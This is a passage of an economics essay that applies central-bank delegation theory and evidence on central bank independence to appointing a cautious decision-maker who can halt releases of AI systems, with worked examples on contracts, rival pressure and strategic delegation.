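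A delegate who can choose a successor may choose someone more cautious than themselves. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, points out that Rogoff's argument for appointing an inflation-averse banker also applies to that banker. By her own standards, she would do better to hand policy to someone even more averse to inflation, who would want to do the same. If the central bank is allowed to set its own objective, this reasoning ends with a banker who gives no weight to unemployment, however much the public cares about it. Walsh therefore wanted governments to have a say in short-run targets. The argument assumes that each banker still feels some temptation to inflate, and real people may not reason this way. Still, it is a reason to give outsiders some say in a safety committee's choice of members and danger thresholds.

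### Changing the pay or the instructions

Instead of looking for an unusual person, appointers could give an ordinary one different incentives. In Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, the government ties the banker's rewards to actual inflation. In the simplified model, a banker with society's preferences pays a penalty of t for each unit of inflation, so the banker's loss is

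½[π² + λ(y − k)²] + tπ

Setting the derivative to zero, as before, gives

π + λ(π − πᵉ + s − k) + t = 0

and therefore πᵉ = λk − t. If the government sets t equal to λk, people expect no inflation, and the outcome is

π = −λs/(1 + λ)

y = s/(1 + λ)

Average inflation is zero, and the banker still cushions every shock exactly as society would like. With λ and k both 1, a bad shock of −1 lowers output by 0.5, compared with 0.76 under Rogoff's best banker. The expected loss is 0.25 in the calm economy and 2.25 in the turbulent one, while under Rogoff's best bankers it is 0.37 and 2.56.

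Walsh's contract does better because its penalty rises by the same amount with each point of inflation. This corrects the banker's tendency to underestimate the harm from inflation, without changing the response to shocks. A banker with a high w instead minds each further point more than the last, and so holds back most when a large shock requires a large response.

For this to work, the banker must share society's preferences. If a banker with w = 3.24 faced the same penalty, average inflation would again be zero, but a shock of −1 would still lower output by 0.76. Appointing an inflation-averse banker is then a disadvantage, because the penalty already offsets the temptation to inflate.

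Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, reached the same result by changing the banker's instructions. The government tells the banker to aim for an inflation rate below the one that is best for society, by exactly the size of the inflation bias. In the simplified model the best rate is zero and the bias is λk, so the target is −λk. The banker's dislike of missing it is

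½(π + λk)² = ½π² + λkπ + ½λ²k²

The term λkπ is Walsh's penalty, and ½λ²k² is a constant that does not affect any decision. Svensson calls a banker with such a target "inflation-target conservative" and Rogoff's banker "weight-conservative".

A low target is probably easier to introduce than a scheme of fines, but the banker misses it in an average year. If society wants inflation of 2% and the bias is one percentage point, the banker's target is 1%, but inflation averages 2%. The public might reasonably wonder whether the target means anything. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, a Bank of England working paper, finds that when the government is unsure of the banker's preferences, a low target also makes inflation considerably more variable than Walsh's contract does.

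### When the temptation varies

The simplified model gives the banker the same temptation every year, so a fixed penalty or target can offset it exactly. Herrendorf and Lockwood drop that assumption in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*. In their model, wage setters learn something about the coming shock before they sign wage contracts. When a year looks bad, they know the banker will be keener than usual to raise output, so they expect more inflation. The bias therefore varies from year to year. If the banker's contract can't allow for each case, a banker who puts extra weight on inflation becomes useful again, even when the government can also use contracts and targets.

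The simplified model shows why. Split the shock s into a part a that people know about when they sign and a part e that they don't. Under Walsh's penalty, inflation is

π = −λa/w − λe/(w + λ)

The response to a is useless because people expect it, so it doesn't affect output. A higher w reduces this response but also weakens the useful response to e. The best w satisfies the same equation as in Rogoff's case, with k²/σ² replaced by the variance of a divided by the variance of e. With λ = 1, the best w is 3.24 if people know half of the variance in advance and 1.51 if they know a tenth of it. The contract removes the average bias, and appointing a cautious person reduces how much the bias varies around that average.

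Svensson similarly concedes in his own paper that if unemployment tends to persist from year to year, the ideal outcome requires both a target that changes with the state of the economy and a weight-conservative banker. Persson and Tabellini (2024), in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, also find that when a contract cannot cover every contingency, a straight-line penalty is not enough, and the best contract includes a penalty on the square of inflation's distance from a target. This penalty is heavier when the bias varies more and lighter when the shocks that the bank ought to cushion are larger. It works much like extra weight on inflation, so in principle a contract could provide Rogoff's kind of caution without a weight-conservative banker.

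The case for a cautious person over a fixed penalty seems, if anything, stronger for AI developers, because one release can matter far more than another. Suppose the delegate bears a personal penalty of 0.6, in the same units as the benefit, each time the developer releases a system. In the earlier example, this lowers the cutoff from 5% to 2%, since (1 − 0.6)/20 is 0.02. Counting harm 2.5 times as heavily has the same effect. But the penalty is too weak when the stakes are high. For a system with a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 200, it lowers the cutoff only to 4.7%, whereas a delegate who counts harm more heavily still halts above 2%. The penalty is also too strong when little is at stake. It would lead the delegate to block a completely safe system with a benefit of 0.5, which the delegate who counts harm more heavily would release.

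### Instructions and pay at an AI developer

OpenAI's board has already had something like a change in instructions. The company's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the board to consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when it decides safety and security issues. Not for Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, calls this the most important concession that California and Delaware obtained when the company restructured.

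Suppose a release would bring the company a profit of 1 on top of the public benefit of 1. A board that counts both halts when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%, and one that counts only the public benefit halts when it exceeds 5%. If the chance is 8%, the duty changes the board's decision from release to halt, but it makes the board only as cautious as society. An instruction to halt at 3%, say, when society's real cutoff is 5%, would match Svensson's target more closely.

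The duty also leaves directors more discretion than these numbers indicate. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who believes that humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead could vote for a risky release for that reason, and could add that revenue pays for the mission. Directors can therefore still weigh financial interests that the duty excludes, by arguing that they serve the mission.

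A ban on holding equity changes the delegate's pay. If a release would raise the value of the delegate's shares by an amount that matters as much to the delegate as 0.6 of public benefit, the delegate's cutoff is 8%. Giving up the shares brings it back to 5%. The ban removes this reward for releasing but leaves others, such as the prospect of a good job in the industry. Walsh's contract would go further and penalize the delegate for each release.

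Someone has to enforce these requirements. An auditor can check whether a delegate owns shares, but it is much harder to check whether directors considered only the mission, because that depends on what they were thinking. The attorneys general could ask for records of a decision, but a careful director can give a mission-based reason for almost any vote. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them (Delaware News, 2025), so it could also act as an enforcer if it is not subject to the same temptation.

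Central banks have the advantage that official statistics measure inflation, though even this measure can be disputed. New Zealand came closest to Walsh's contract, with a published inflation target of 0–2% and a governor who could lose the job for missing it. When the Reserve Bank forecast that inflation would exceed 3% in 1995, it argued that its own measure of underlying inflation would peak at 1.9%, within the target. Walsh took this as a sign that a central bank could get around even carefully designed accountability.

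Catastrophe is a far worse measure of a delegate's performance than inflation is of a central bank's. It may never happen under a reckless delegate, and if it does, a penalty comes too late. Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, addresses a milder version of this problem. Interest rates may take up to two years to affect inflation, and other events intervene, so he suggests judging a central bank by its forecast. Appointers could likewise have delegates record an estimate of the risk before each decision, and have outsiders review both the estimate and its reasoning. Persson and Tabellini report that Sweden's parliament has commissioned four outside evaluations of its central bank's policy. They think that reputation probably motivates central bankers much more than material rewards do, and that accountability works better when a central bank's target is set by the politicians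 it answers to. AI developers, by contrast, mostly write their own danger thresholds.

A government that cannot keep a promise of low inflation might not keep a contract with its central banker either. Walsh answers that institutions are harder to change than policies, especially when the government must announce any change publicly. A company can change a delegate's instructions or pay much less formally, and would most want to do so when a halt was due. A delegate who personally cares more about harm would stay cautious without an enforcer, although the appointers could still replace that person.

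## What the record of central banks shows

Rogoff's model predicts that handing policy to an inflation-averse banker will lower average inflation. It also predicts that output will be less steady, because such a banker does less to cushion shocks, and that reducing inflation will cause little loss of output if people believe the banker is averse to inflation. The first prediction has held up fairly well, but the other two have not. However, nearly all the tests compare more and less independent central banks, and independent bankers aren't necessarily cautious.

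### Lower inflation

Most researchers start with an index of how much independence the law gives each central bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reviews the early indexes. Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini asked fifteen yes-or-no questions, such as whether the governor's term lasts more than five years. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti combined sixteen features of a bank's charter into a score between 0 and 1.

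*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen mostly rich countries using data from 1955 to 1988. It averaged two earlier indices of central bank independence and plotted each country's score against its economic results. Countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation. The Congressional Research Service points out that the plots did not account for other differences between the countries. The plots also combined data from after the early 1970s with data from before, when exchange rates were fixed and most central banks had much less control over inflation.

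Researchers who did allow for other differences between countries disagreed. Jeffrey Fuhrer found that the link between independence and lower inflation disappeared in the same countries. Campillo and Miron found that independence still went with much lower inflation in eighteen high-income countries from 1973 to 1994. With so few countries, the result can easily depend on which other factors a researcher includes.

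Later studies use much larger samples. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Garriga and Rodriguez, 2019) covers 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and compares each country with itself at different times. For a full democracy with a flexible exchange rate, raising the central bank's independence score from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers predicted inflation from 14.8% to 7.5%. For an autocracy, the same increase lowers predicted inflation only from 12.6% to 11.5%. The effect is statistically significant only from about the middle of the democracy scale upwards.

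Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) had earlier found a benefit only in countries that placed intermediate constraints on their politicians. Strongly constrained governments already had reasonably good policy, and weakly constrained ones could ignore the new law. Their paper, *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, also describes a "seesaw effect", in which a government that loses control of monetary policy pursues the same ends by other means, such as public spending. A developer that could not release a system might similarly use it more internally, unless the delegate's powers covered that too.

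*Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) uses an index covering 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. It estimates that moving from a score of 0.25 to 0.75 eventually lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and about 10 points in developing ones. The full effect takes around ten years, though the estimates imply that more than half comes within about two. Inflation in one year depends heavily on inflation in previous years, so a small initial reduction carries forward and builds up. In the paper's model, the eventual effect is nearly three times the initial one.

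Athanasopoulos and colleagues note that other recent studies find weaker effects in advanced economies, especially since 2000. By contrast, *Central Bank Independence and Monetary Policy Effectiveness in the Middle East* (2026), which also covers Central Asia and the Caucasus, reports a link that has strengthened over time.

According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), a European Central Bank study found that an average reform raised credibility by 6% after ten years. But the study measured credibility by how close inflation came to official targets, which is not direct evidence that people believed the bank would meet them. A bank can meet its target in a year when people expected higher inflation, and in Rogoff's model the unexpectedly low inflation reduces employment.

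### Less steady output

Inflation seems to be steadier under independent central banks, as the model predicts. *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Volatility in Developing Countries* (Garriga and Rodriguez, 2023) found this in 96 countries, and Alesina and Summers had already found it in richer ones. However, Alesina and Summers found little evidence that independence affected the level or variability of growth and unemployment, and Grilli and his coauthors called independence a "free lunch".

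In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, Debelle and Fischer looked for a trade-off between steady inflation and steady growth. They found that countries with steadier inflation between 1960 and 1992 also had steadier growth, although the relationship was no longer statistically significant when Greece was excluded. Countries with steadier inflation should have had less steady growth if they had all faced the same shocks and their central banks had differed only in how much they disliked inflation.

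Differences between countries could hide a trade-off. Debelle and Fischer suspected that countries with independent central banks also have more disciplined governments, which cause fewer shocks. These central banks may also have more capable staff, who manage both inflation and output better.

Alberto Alesina and Roberta Gatti gave a further explanation in 1995. Elections themselves cause instability, because people sign contracts without knowing which party will set policy. Suppose that in the calm economy of the earlier example, one party would produce average inflation of 0.5 and the other 1.5, and each is equally likely to win. People expect 1, so output ends up half a unit too high or too low, depending on the winner. This adds 0.25 to the variance of output. Shocks add another 0.25 if both parties cushion them as society would like, for a total of 0.50. Rogoff's best banker ignores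 the election but cushions shocks less, which gives a variance of 0.58. A difference this small could hardly be detected in data from sixteen countries. If the parties were further apart, output would be steadier under the banker.

The result may also depend on how researchers measure stability. In a comment printed with Debelle and Fischer's paper, the economist Robert Hall doubted that the variance of growth was a good measure, and noted that countries with stricter central banks tended to have worse recessions. Germany and the United States fit Rogoff's prediction better than the full sample does. Their average growth from 1960 to 1992 was the same, but Germany had a lower variance of quarterly inflation (0.43 compared with 0.69) and a higher variance of growth (1.42 compared with 0.88). Two countries prove little, but it would still be unwise to conclude from the larger samples that caution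 has no drawbacks.

### The cost of reducing inflation

Economists measure the output lost in reducing inflation by the sacrifice ratio, which is the percentage of GDP lost for each percentage point that inflation falls. A credible central bank should have a low ratio, because people believe its announcement that inflation will fall and agree to smaller wage rises.

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, was widely thought to be among the most credible in the world. Debelle and Fischer compared its record with the Federal Reserve's, mostly using another economist's estimates of lost output.

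| Country and period | Output lost (% of GDP) | Fall in inflation (points) | Sacrifice ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1969–71 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| United States, 1974–76 | 9.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| United States, 1980–84 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| United States, 1989–93 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Germany, 1965–67 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Germany, 1973–77 | 11.2 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Germany, 1981–86 | 21.2 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

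In the early 1980s, output losses per percentage point of lower inflation were almost twice as large in Germany as in the United States. Across industrial countries, output losses in recessions were larger where central banks were more independent. The economist Adam Posen separately found the same relationship. The relationship held after Debelle and Fischer controlled for initial inflation and for differences in labor markets, such as the generosity of unemployment benefits. They concluded that workers and firms give independent central banks no credibility bonus, and that these banks "have to prove their toughness repeatedly, by being tough."

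According to the Congressional Research Service, Posen's explanation is that independence has two opposing effects. People may adjust their expectations faster when an independent bank changes course. But people who trust a bank to keep inflation steady are also more willing to sign contracts that fix wages and prices in money terms. Because of those contracts, wages and prices adjust more slowly when the bank tightens policy, so output has to fall further. If trust halves the gap between expected and actual inflation but doubles the output lost for each point of that gap, the total lost output does not change.

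This is weaker evidence against Rogoff than it may seem. The early studies covered few episodes, and oil prices and other shocks contributed to several of the recessions. Still, the evidence does not support the hope that people will believe a formally independent body as soon as it makes an announcement.

### What the indices leave out

In Eijffinger and Hoeberichts's formula, 1 + γ(w − 1), γ is the banker's independence, which legal indexes are meant to measure, and w is the banker's aversion to inflation, which is the subject of Rogoff's result. If w is 1, more independence has no effect. The link between independence and low inflation therefore suggests that independent bankers were usually stricter than the governments they replaced, but it does not show that they were stricter than society, as Rogoff recommended.

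The indices also measure independence only roughly. Eijffinger and de Haan, in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, found that recent indices differ strikingly in how they score some central banks, even though most follow Cukierman's original design. Many give a higher score to banks with a legal duty to keep prices stable. Debelle and Fischer thought this made the main finding nearly a tautology.

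Debelle and Fischer therefore separated the parts of one index for seventeen industrial countries. Inflation was lower where the law made price stability a goal, and where the bank could set interest rates and did not have to finance the government. The price stability goal was significant only when they left the other parts out. Rules about appointments and the bank's relationship with the government had no significant effect. Garriga and Rodriguez, by contrast, found that all the main parts of their index, including the rules about personnel, were associated with lower inflation in developing countries.

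This is a reason for those who appoint an AI developer's decision-maker not to rely on long terms and formal appointment procedures alone. The choice of person may still matter, because a law that gives a central bank governor a seven-year term could protect either a strict governor or a lenient one.

A central bank's independence in practice can also differ from its independence in law. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) found no relationship between legal independence and how far long-term inflation expectations exceeded official targets. In countries where governments routinely changed governors for political reasons, expectations exceeded targets by more than two percentage points.

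### Common causes of independence and low inflation

A country whose people hate inflation may give its central bank a strong charter and elect governments that would have kept inflation low without one. *Monetary Commitment, Institutional Constraints and Inflation* (Freytag and Schneider, 2007) summarizes Posen's argument that the financial sector's dislike of inflation causes both the strong charter and the low inflation. Inflation reduces the real value of loans banks have already made, so they have good reason to support a strict central bank. If Posen is right, copying the charter in a country without such supporters would achieve little.

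A government's general competence could have a similar effect. EconoFact's *The Erosion of Central Bank Independence* (2025) shows that countries with more effective governments tended to have lower inflation between 2000 and 2023. Such governments may also be more likely to respect a central bank's independence.

The larger studies compare each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything constant, such as a lasting national dislike of inflation. This does not help if public opinion turned against inflation shortly before the law changed. Researchers have therefore looked for reasons to reform that are unrelated to a country's own inflation. Garriga and Rodriguez used the average independence of central banks in the same region, since countries often copy their neighbors. Athanasopoulos and colleagues used a similar regional measure, along with the past independence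 of a country's central bank and whether the country had recently been in an International Monetary Fund program.

For this method to work, neighbors' laws must affect a country's inflation only through its own law. That is doubtful, because hostility to inflation can spread across borders along with the legislation. IMF programs often require changes to government budgets, which can lower inflation directly. Even so, independence probably does reduce inflation, since several methods with different weaknesses support that conclusion. The effect is probably smaller where independence has few political supporters.

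An AI developer's delegate may also need supporters. Employees, customers or regulators who want the company to keep its promise could make it hard for the company to ignore a decision to halt. But if these groups are already strong, the company may halt even without a delegate, and an outsider could easily give the delegate too much credit.

### Evidence about individual central bankers

Announcements of new governors allow a more direct test, because the person changes while the law usually stays the same. Kuttner and Posen (2010), in *Do Markets Care Who Chairs the Central Bank?*, collected announcements from 15 countries over 30 years and found that exchange rates reacted significantly, especially when the choice was a surprise. In the working-paper version, Kuttner and Posen (2007) found that bond yields also reacted to unexpected appointments.

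Investors evidently think it matters who the governor is, but their reactions are not enough to tell why. In an early draft, Kuttner and Posen (2006) suggested that a new governor might be more or less likely to keep the bank's promises, or might care more or less about inflation relative to output. In the final study, they found that markets do not generally treat new governors as lacking credibility.

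The reactions were largest at banks that lacked either independence or a nominal anchor, such as an inflation target or a fixed exchange rate. This seems to conflict with Eijffinger and Hoeberichts's formula, in which a banker's preferences matter more when the bank is independent. One explanation is that the choice of governor for a dependent bank reveals what the government wants. Another is that governors have more room for judgment at a bank without an anchor. An AI developer that can rewrite its safety framework resembles a bank with a weak anchor, so outsiders may learn more from its choice of delegate.

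Bolhuis and colleagues studied 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024, which provides some evidence on whether the type of governor matters. They called governors orthodox if they used conventional tools and kept monetary policy separate from government finances. After a politically motivated change, long-term inflation expectations rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage point within two years if the new governor was unorthodox, but did not change if the new governor was orthodox.

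Only eighteen governors were both unorthodox and politically chosen. The classification drew on news coverage of each governor's whole term, so some may count as unorthodox because of what they did after expectations had already moved. Because the comparison is between lenient and ordinary governors, it suggests that an unusually incautious delegate can do harm, but it provides little evidence about whether an unusually cautious one does good.

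Paul Volcker is the best-known example of an unusually strict central banker. When he became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979, the bank's legal independence was much the same as it had been earlier in the decade. American inflation averaged 7.1% in the 1970s, 5.6% in the 1980s and 3.0% in the 1990s. A change of chairman might explain this fall, which an index of legal independence cannot.

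The fall in inflation between 1980 and 1984 had the lowest sacrifice ratio of the seven episodes in the table, even though many people seem to have doubted Volcker's policy at first. But prices tend to adjust more quickly when inflation is high, so lowering inflation by each point takes a smaller loss of output. The total loss was still far larger than in the other American episodes. Volcker's case suggests that a determined person can persist through a severe recession, and that persistence may create credibility that the appointment alone did not.

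Inflation was falling elsewhere too. In Britain, average inflation fell from 12.6% in the 1970s to 7.4% in the 1980s, while the central bank still answered to the Treasury. Governments and voters in many countries had become less willing to accept high inflation, which may also have made it politically possible for Volcker to continue. His record can't show how much of the fall in inflation was due to him.

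### A rare and irreversible harm

Central banks provide new data every year. Garriga and Rodriguez's main estimates use 2,241 annual observations from 108 countries, and a country can still be observed after a bad year. Catastrophes caused by AI systems would not provide a comparable record.

Suppose each system released by an ordinary board carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, and each one released by a cautious delegate carries a 1% chance. The chance of fifty releases without a catastrophe is 36% under the board and 61% under the delegate, so a clean record would hardly distinguish them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test, researchers would need about 2,300 releases under each. That many releases would be expected to cause about 46 catastrophes under ordinary boards and 23 under cautious delegates.

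The losses from a halt would be much easier to see than its benefits. A company would know how long each halt had lasted, how much revenue it had lost and which employees had left, but it would rarely know whether the halt had prevented anything. Central bankers had an advantage because the public had lived through the inflation of the 1970s and could see it fall. Even a delegate who always made the right decision might have only losses to show for it, and the appointers could gradually come to think the appointment was a mistake.

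Smaller incidents, such as outsiders breaking a safeguard, happen more often than catastrophes and could show whether cautious delegates make better decisions about ordinary risks. People would still have to judge whether the same delegates would also prevent catastrophes.

The evidence about institutions probably applies better to AI developers, since it depends less on the type of harm. Governments that faced few constraints gained little from making their central banks legally independent, and a company that can easily change its own rules may gain just as little from an independent safety committee. Central bank reforms also took about ten years to have their full effect, and an AI developer could face its most important halt decision much sooner.

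## How a cautious decision-maker changes what rivals, regulators and staff expect

Appointing a cautious delegate may change how other people behave, even if nobody can show that she prevented a catastrophe. Rogoff's banker helps society entirely by changing what workers and firms expect. Employees, regulators, investors and rivals likewise base their decisions partly on whether they expect an AI developer to halt. Some of their responses would make the world safer, but others could make it more dangerous.

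### What each group would do if it believed the promise

A believable promise could help a developer keep staff as well as recruit them. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* reports that employees continue to resign from AI companies because they think the companies invest too little in safety.

Employees might also work on different things. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of the company's policy, describes how Anthropic tried to stop users from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Teams with different managers and priorities had to build filters into the company's products, deal with complaints about false alarms and get outside partners to run the same filters. The author believes the models would have been less secure without something very much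 like the old policy, which gave everyone a clear common goal.

The next set of safeguards had the opposite effect, and staff felt less urgency. The company's leaders thought its models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and the author saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers by then without slowing down drastically, potentially for years. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or make small improvements and hope the models crossed the thresholds later than expected. A delegate whose standard seems impossible to meet could therefore get less safety work out of a company than a more lenient delegate would.

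Regulators have already built on developers' frameworks when writing laws. If they believed the promise, they might also decide that a company with a strict delegate needs less supervision. That would be a mistake if the company could later replace the delegate.

Investors who believe a developer's promise to halt would expect interruptions to revenue and might offer less money, so the promise can be expensive even if the developer never has to halt. Some might accept this because a catastrophe would also destroy their investment. A developer could reassure other investors by holding enough cash to survive a long delay. Rivals' reactions are the hardest to predict, and pressure from rivals is the most likely reason a developer would break its promise.

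### The halt cutoff when a rival is about to release

Let b be the benefit of releasing a system, as the decision-maker counts it, H the harm from a catastrophe and w the weight that this person puts on harm. The decision-maker halts when the estimated probability of catastrophe is above

b/(wH)

In the earlier example, b is 1 and H is 20, so an ordinary board's cutoff is 5%. Now suppose a rival is about to release a comparable system. The company would lose customers and perhaps investors by waiting, so the benefit of releasing rises to 3. The board's cutoff then rises to 15%, even if its members are as worried about catastrophe as before.

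Under this pressure, a delegate who weighs harm three times as heavily as the board has a cutoff of 3/60, or 5%, so she would keep the promise the board made in calmer times. When there is no rival, however, her cutoff is 1/60, or about 1.7%. She would then block a system with a 3% chance of catastrophe, which the board would be right to release by its original standard.

How much this matters depends on whether society shares in the extra benefit of 2. Suppose half of all decisions come under pressure from a rival and the estimated probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20%. The last two columns of the table give the average net benefit to society per decision, counting a halt as zero.

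| Decision-maker | Cutoff without a rival | Cutoff with a rival | Net benefit if only the company gains the extra 2 | Net benefit if society gains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board | 5% | 15% | −0.125 | 0.625 |
| Weighs harm 2.5 times as heavily | 2% | 6% | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Weighs harm 3 times as heavily | 1.7% | 5% | 0.097 | 0.347 |
| Ordinary weight, ignores the extra 2 | 5% | 5% | 0.125 | 0.375 |

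If only the company gains, the ordinary board does worse than a board that never released anything. The best weight is 2.5, slightly less than would fully offset the pressure, because a somewhat less cautious delegate blocks fewer good systems when there is no rival. If pressure affected only one decision in ten, the best weight would be 1.5. But a person with ordinary views who ignored the company's gain would do better than any of these delegates.

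If the extra benefit is real, the board is right to raise its cutoff, and the delegate who weighs harm three times as heavily loses nearly half of the value.

### Whether society gains when a developer keeps its lead

When a company releases a product before a rival does, most of the extra revenue it earns would otherwise have gone to that rival. Customers benefit somewhat from getting the product earlier or getting a better one.

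Anthropic argues that staying competitive also has a safety benefit, because responsible developers that fall behind would lose their ability to do safety research. This is possible, since a developer with no advanced models would find it harder to study their dangers, and governments might pay less attention to its advice. But every developer can claim to be the responsible one, and they can't all be more careful than their rivals. Appointers could ask how the company used its earlier leads, for example whether it spent the time on safety research or on its next product.

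A rival's release can also make the company's own release less valuable to society. If the rival's system would give the public 80% of the benefit anyway, the company's system adds only 0.2. If the company's system also brings a separate danger, with the full harm of 20, society's cutoff falls from 5% to 1%, while the company's rises to 15%. But if the danger is that criminals will misuse either system in much the same way, the company's system may add only a fifth of the harm, which would leave society's cutoff at 5%.

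Before a rival puts them under pressure, appointers should settle which effects of competition the delegate may count when deciding whether to halt. They could reasonably let her count a lower risk of catastrophe elsewhere if there is evidence for it, but not the company's revenue.

### Choosing a delegate to influence a rival

So far we have treated the rival's behavior as fixed. Economists use the term "strategic delegation" for choosing a representative with unusual preferences in order to change what someone else does. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of "the conspicuous delegation of authority to a military commander of known motivation". An enemy may doubt that a government would carry out a threat that would also hurt its own side, but believe that this commander would.

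Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, applied the idea to business. Firm A is deciding whether to enter a market that firm B controls. Entry is profitable only if B does not fight, and once A has entered, B makes more money by sharing the market than by fighting. A foresees this and enters. If B's owners hand the decision to a manager who would fight anyway, A stays out and B earns more than it would under a manager who cared only about profit.

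The kind of manager owners should choose depends on how the rival will react. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied competing owners who write pay contracts for their managers. Owners reward production beyond what it adds to profit when firms compete on how much they produce, but they reward managers by less than the profit they add when firms with differing products compete on price.

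For example, suppose two firms can produce at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Two profit-maximizing managers would each produce 4 and earn 16. If one owner appoints a manager who is committed to producing 6, the other firm does best to cut back to 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the second earns 9. The aggressive manager raises the first firm's profit because the rival produces less. But if both owners appoint aggressive managers, and each makes the best choice given the other's, each firm produces 4.8 and earns only about 11.5. When firms compete on price instead, a firm that expects its rival to charge more can charge more too, so a less aggressive manager encourages the rival to be less aggressive.

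A cautious delegate similarly helps most if rivals respond by becoming more cautious too. Suppose a system has an 8% chance of catastrophe and only the company gains from beating its rival. The ordinary board would release the system under pressure, at a net loss to society of 0.6. The delegate who weighs harm three times as heavily halts, avoiding this loss. If the rival then feels able to finish its own safety tests, and this cuts its system's risk from 8% to 4%, society gains a further 0.8. But if the rival sees a chance to take the lead and cuts its tests short, a rise of three percentage points in its system's risk would cancel the benefit of the halt.

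How a rival responds probably depends on its position. A developer that is rushing because it fears being left behind has less reason to rush if the leader will stop at a known level of danger. A developer that is level with the leader and competing for the same customers may hurry to win them during the halt. Economists call a similar problem in climate policy "leakage", where other countries may burn more fuel if one burns less. In Harstad's (2024) model in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, leakage can range from zero to 100%. It is zero if each extra ton of emissions does the same harm however much countries already emit. If a halt only moved the same use to an equally dangerous rival, leakage would be 100%.

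#### When restraint is contagious

Nishimura and Terai's *Strategic Voting on Environmental Policy Making* (2010) works out when voters should choose a delegate greener than themselves. In the model, two countries each spend on a shared environment. If one country's spending can easily replace the other's, a greener delegate lets the other country do less, so voters choose a delegate less green than themselves. If the worse of the two countries determines the result, effort by one is wasted without effort by the other. In the extreme case, voters choose delegates who care twice as much about the environment as they do, and both countries end up with the best level of spending. Nishimura and Terai suggest that sulfur pollution is close to this case, and that this helps explain why countries met the reductions they had promised in the Helsinki Protocol and why some exceeded them.

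A single careless developer could cause an AI catastrophe that harms everybody, so making one's own system safer is worth more if the rival is unlikely to cause one. At the levels of risk used here, though, this effect is tiny. If the rival reduces its risk from 8% to 4%, the chance that it causes no catastrophe rises from 92% to 96%, so safety at the first developer becomes about 4% more valuable. If the rival's risk fell from 80% to 40%, the value of the first developer's safety would triple. While risks are small, commercial competition is likely to matter much more than this effect.

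Developers could also make restraint conditional. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which safe development is slower and costs more, while unsafe development may lead to a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, developers tend to choose unsafe development even though safe development would be collectively better. Before racing, they may agree to be safe, and anyone who breaks the agreement faces a penalty that slows them down. In that range of risk, these agreements produce safer behavior than punishment alone.

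These percentages are so high because the model leaves out harm to outsiders. In the model, developers also copy whatever has worked for others instead of planning ahead. But it shows the value of committing to safety on the condition that rivals make the same commitment. Rivals have no reason to match a delegate who will halt whatever they do, but they have something to gain from matching one who will halt at 5% if they do the same and at 10% otherwise. The drawback is that she will release more dangerous systems if they refuse.

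### The case for a less cautious negotiator

If developers or countries negotiate over how much each should do, caution can be a disadvantage. In Harstad's model, each country's payoff is

aX − ½(k + x)²

where x is what it contributes to a shared goal such as cutting emissions, X is the total from all countries, a is how much it values that total, and a higher k makes contributing more expensive. Suppose there are two countries with a = 1 and k = 0. Acting alone, each contributes 1 and gets 1.5. If they negotiate, each contributes 2 and gets 2.

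Now suppose one country sends a negotiator with k = 1, who finds contributing more painful than the voters do. This country agrees to contribute only 1, while the other still contributes 2. Its voters get 2.5 and the other country's voters get 1. If both countries send such negotiators, each contributes 1 and gets 1.5, the same as without negotiations.

Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, also found that voters are tempted to elect politicians less green than themselves. In the extreme case of fully global pollution, the elected politicians ignore the environment and their agreement achieves nothing. Politicians can be greener, and voters better off, when governments cannot negotiate at all. But delegation can hurt voters even without negotiations. Siqueira (2003), in *International externalities, strategic interaction, and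 domestic politics*, finds that when countries tax a polluting good independently, voters who delegate the choice of tax may end up worse off than if they had not.

Other assumptions lead to less gloomy results. Altamirano Cabrera (2008) studies two dissimilar countries and finds that voters in one choose a greener government and voters in the other a less green one, but their agreement still reduces pollution more than no agreement would. Spycher and Winkler (2022) find that delegation cancels the benefits of modest agreements if countries choose their representatives after joining, but can achieve the best outcome for voters if they choose them before.

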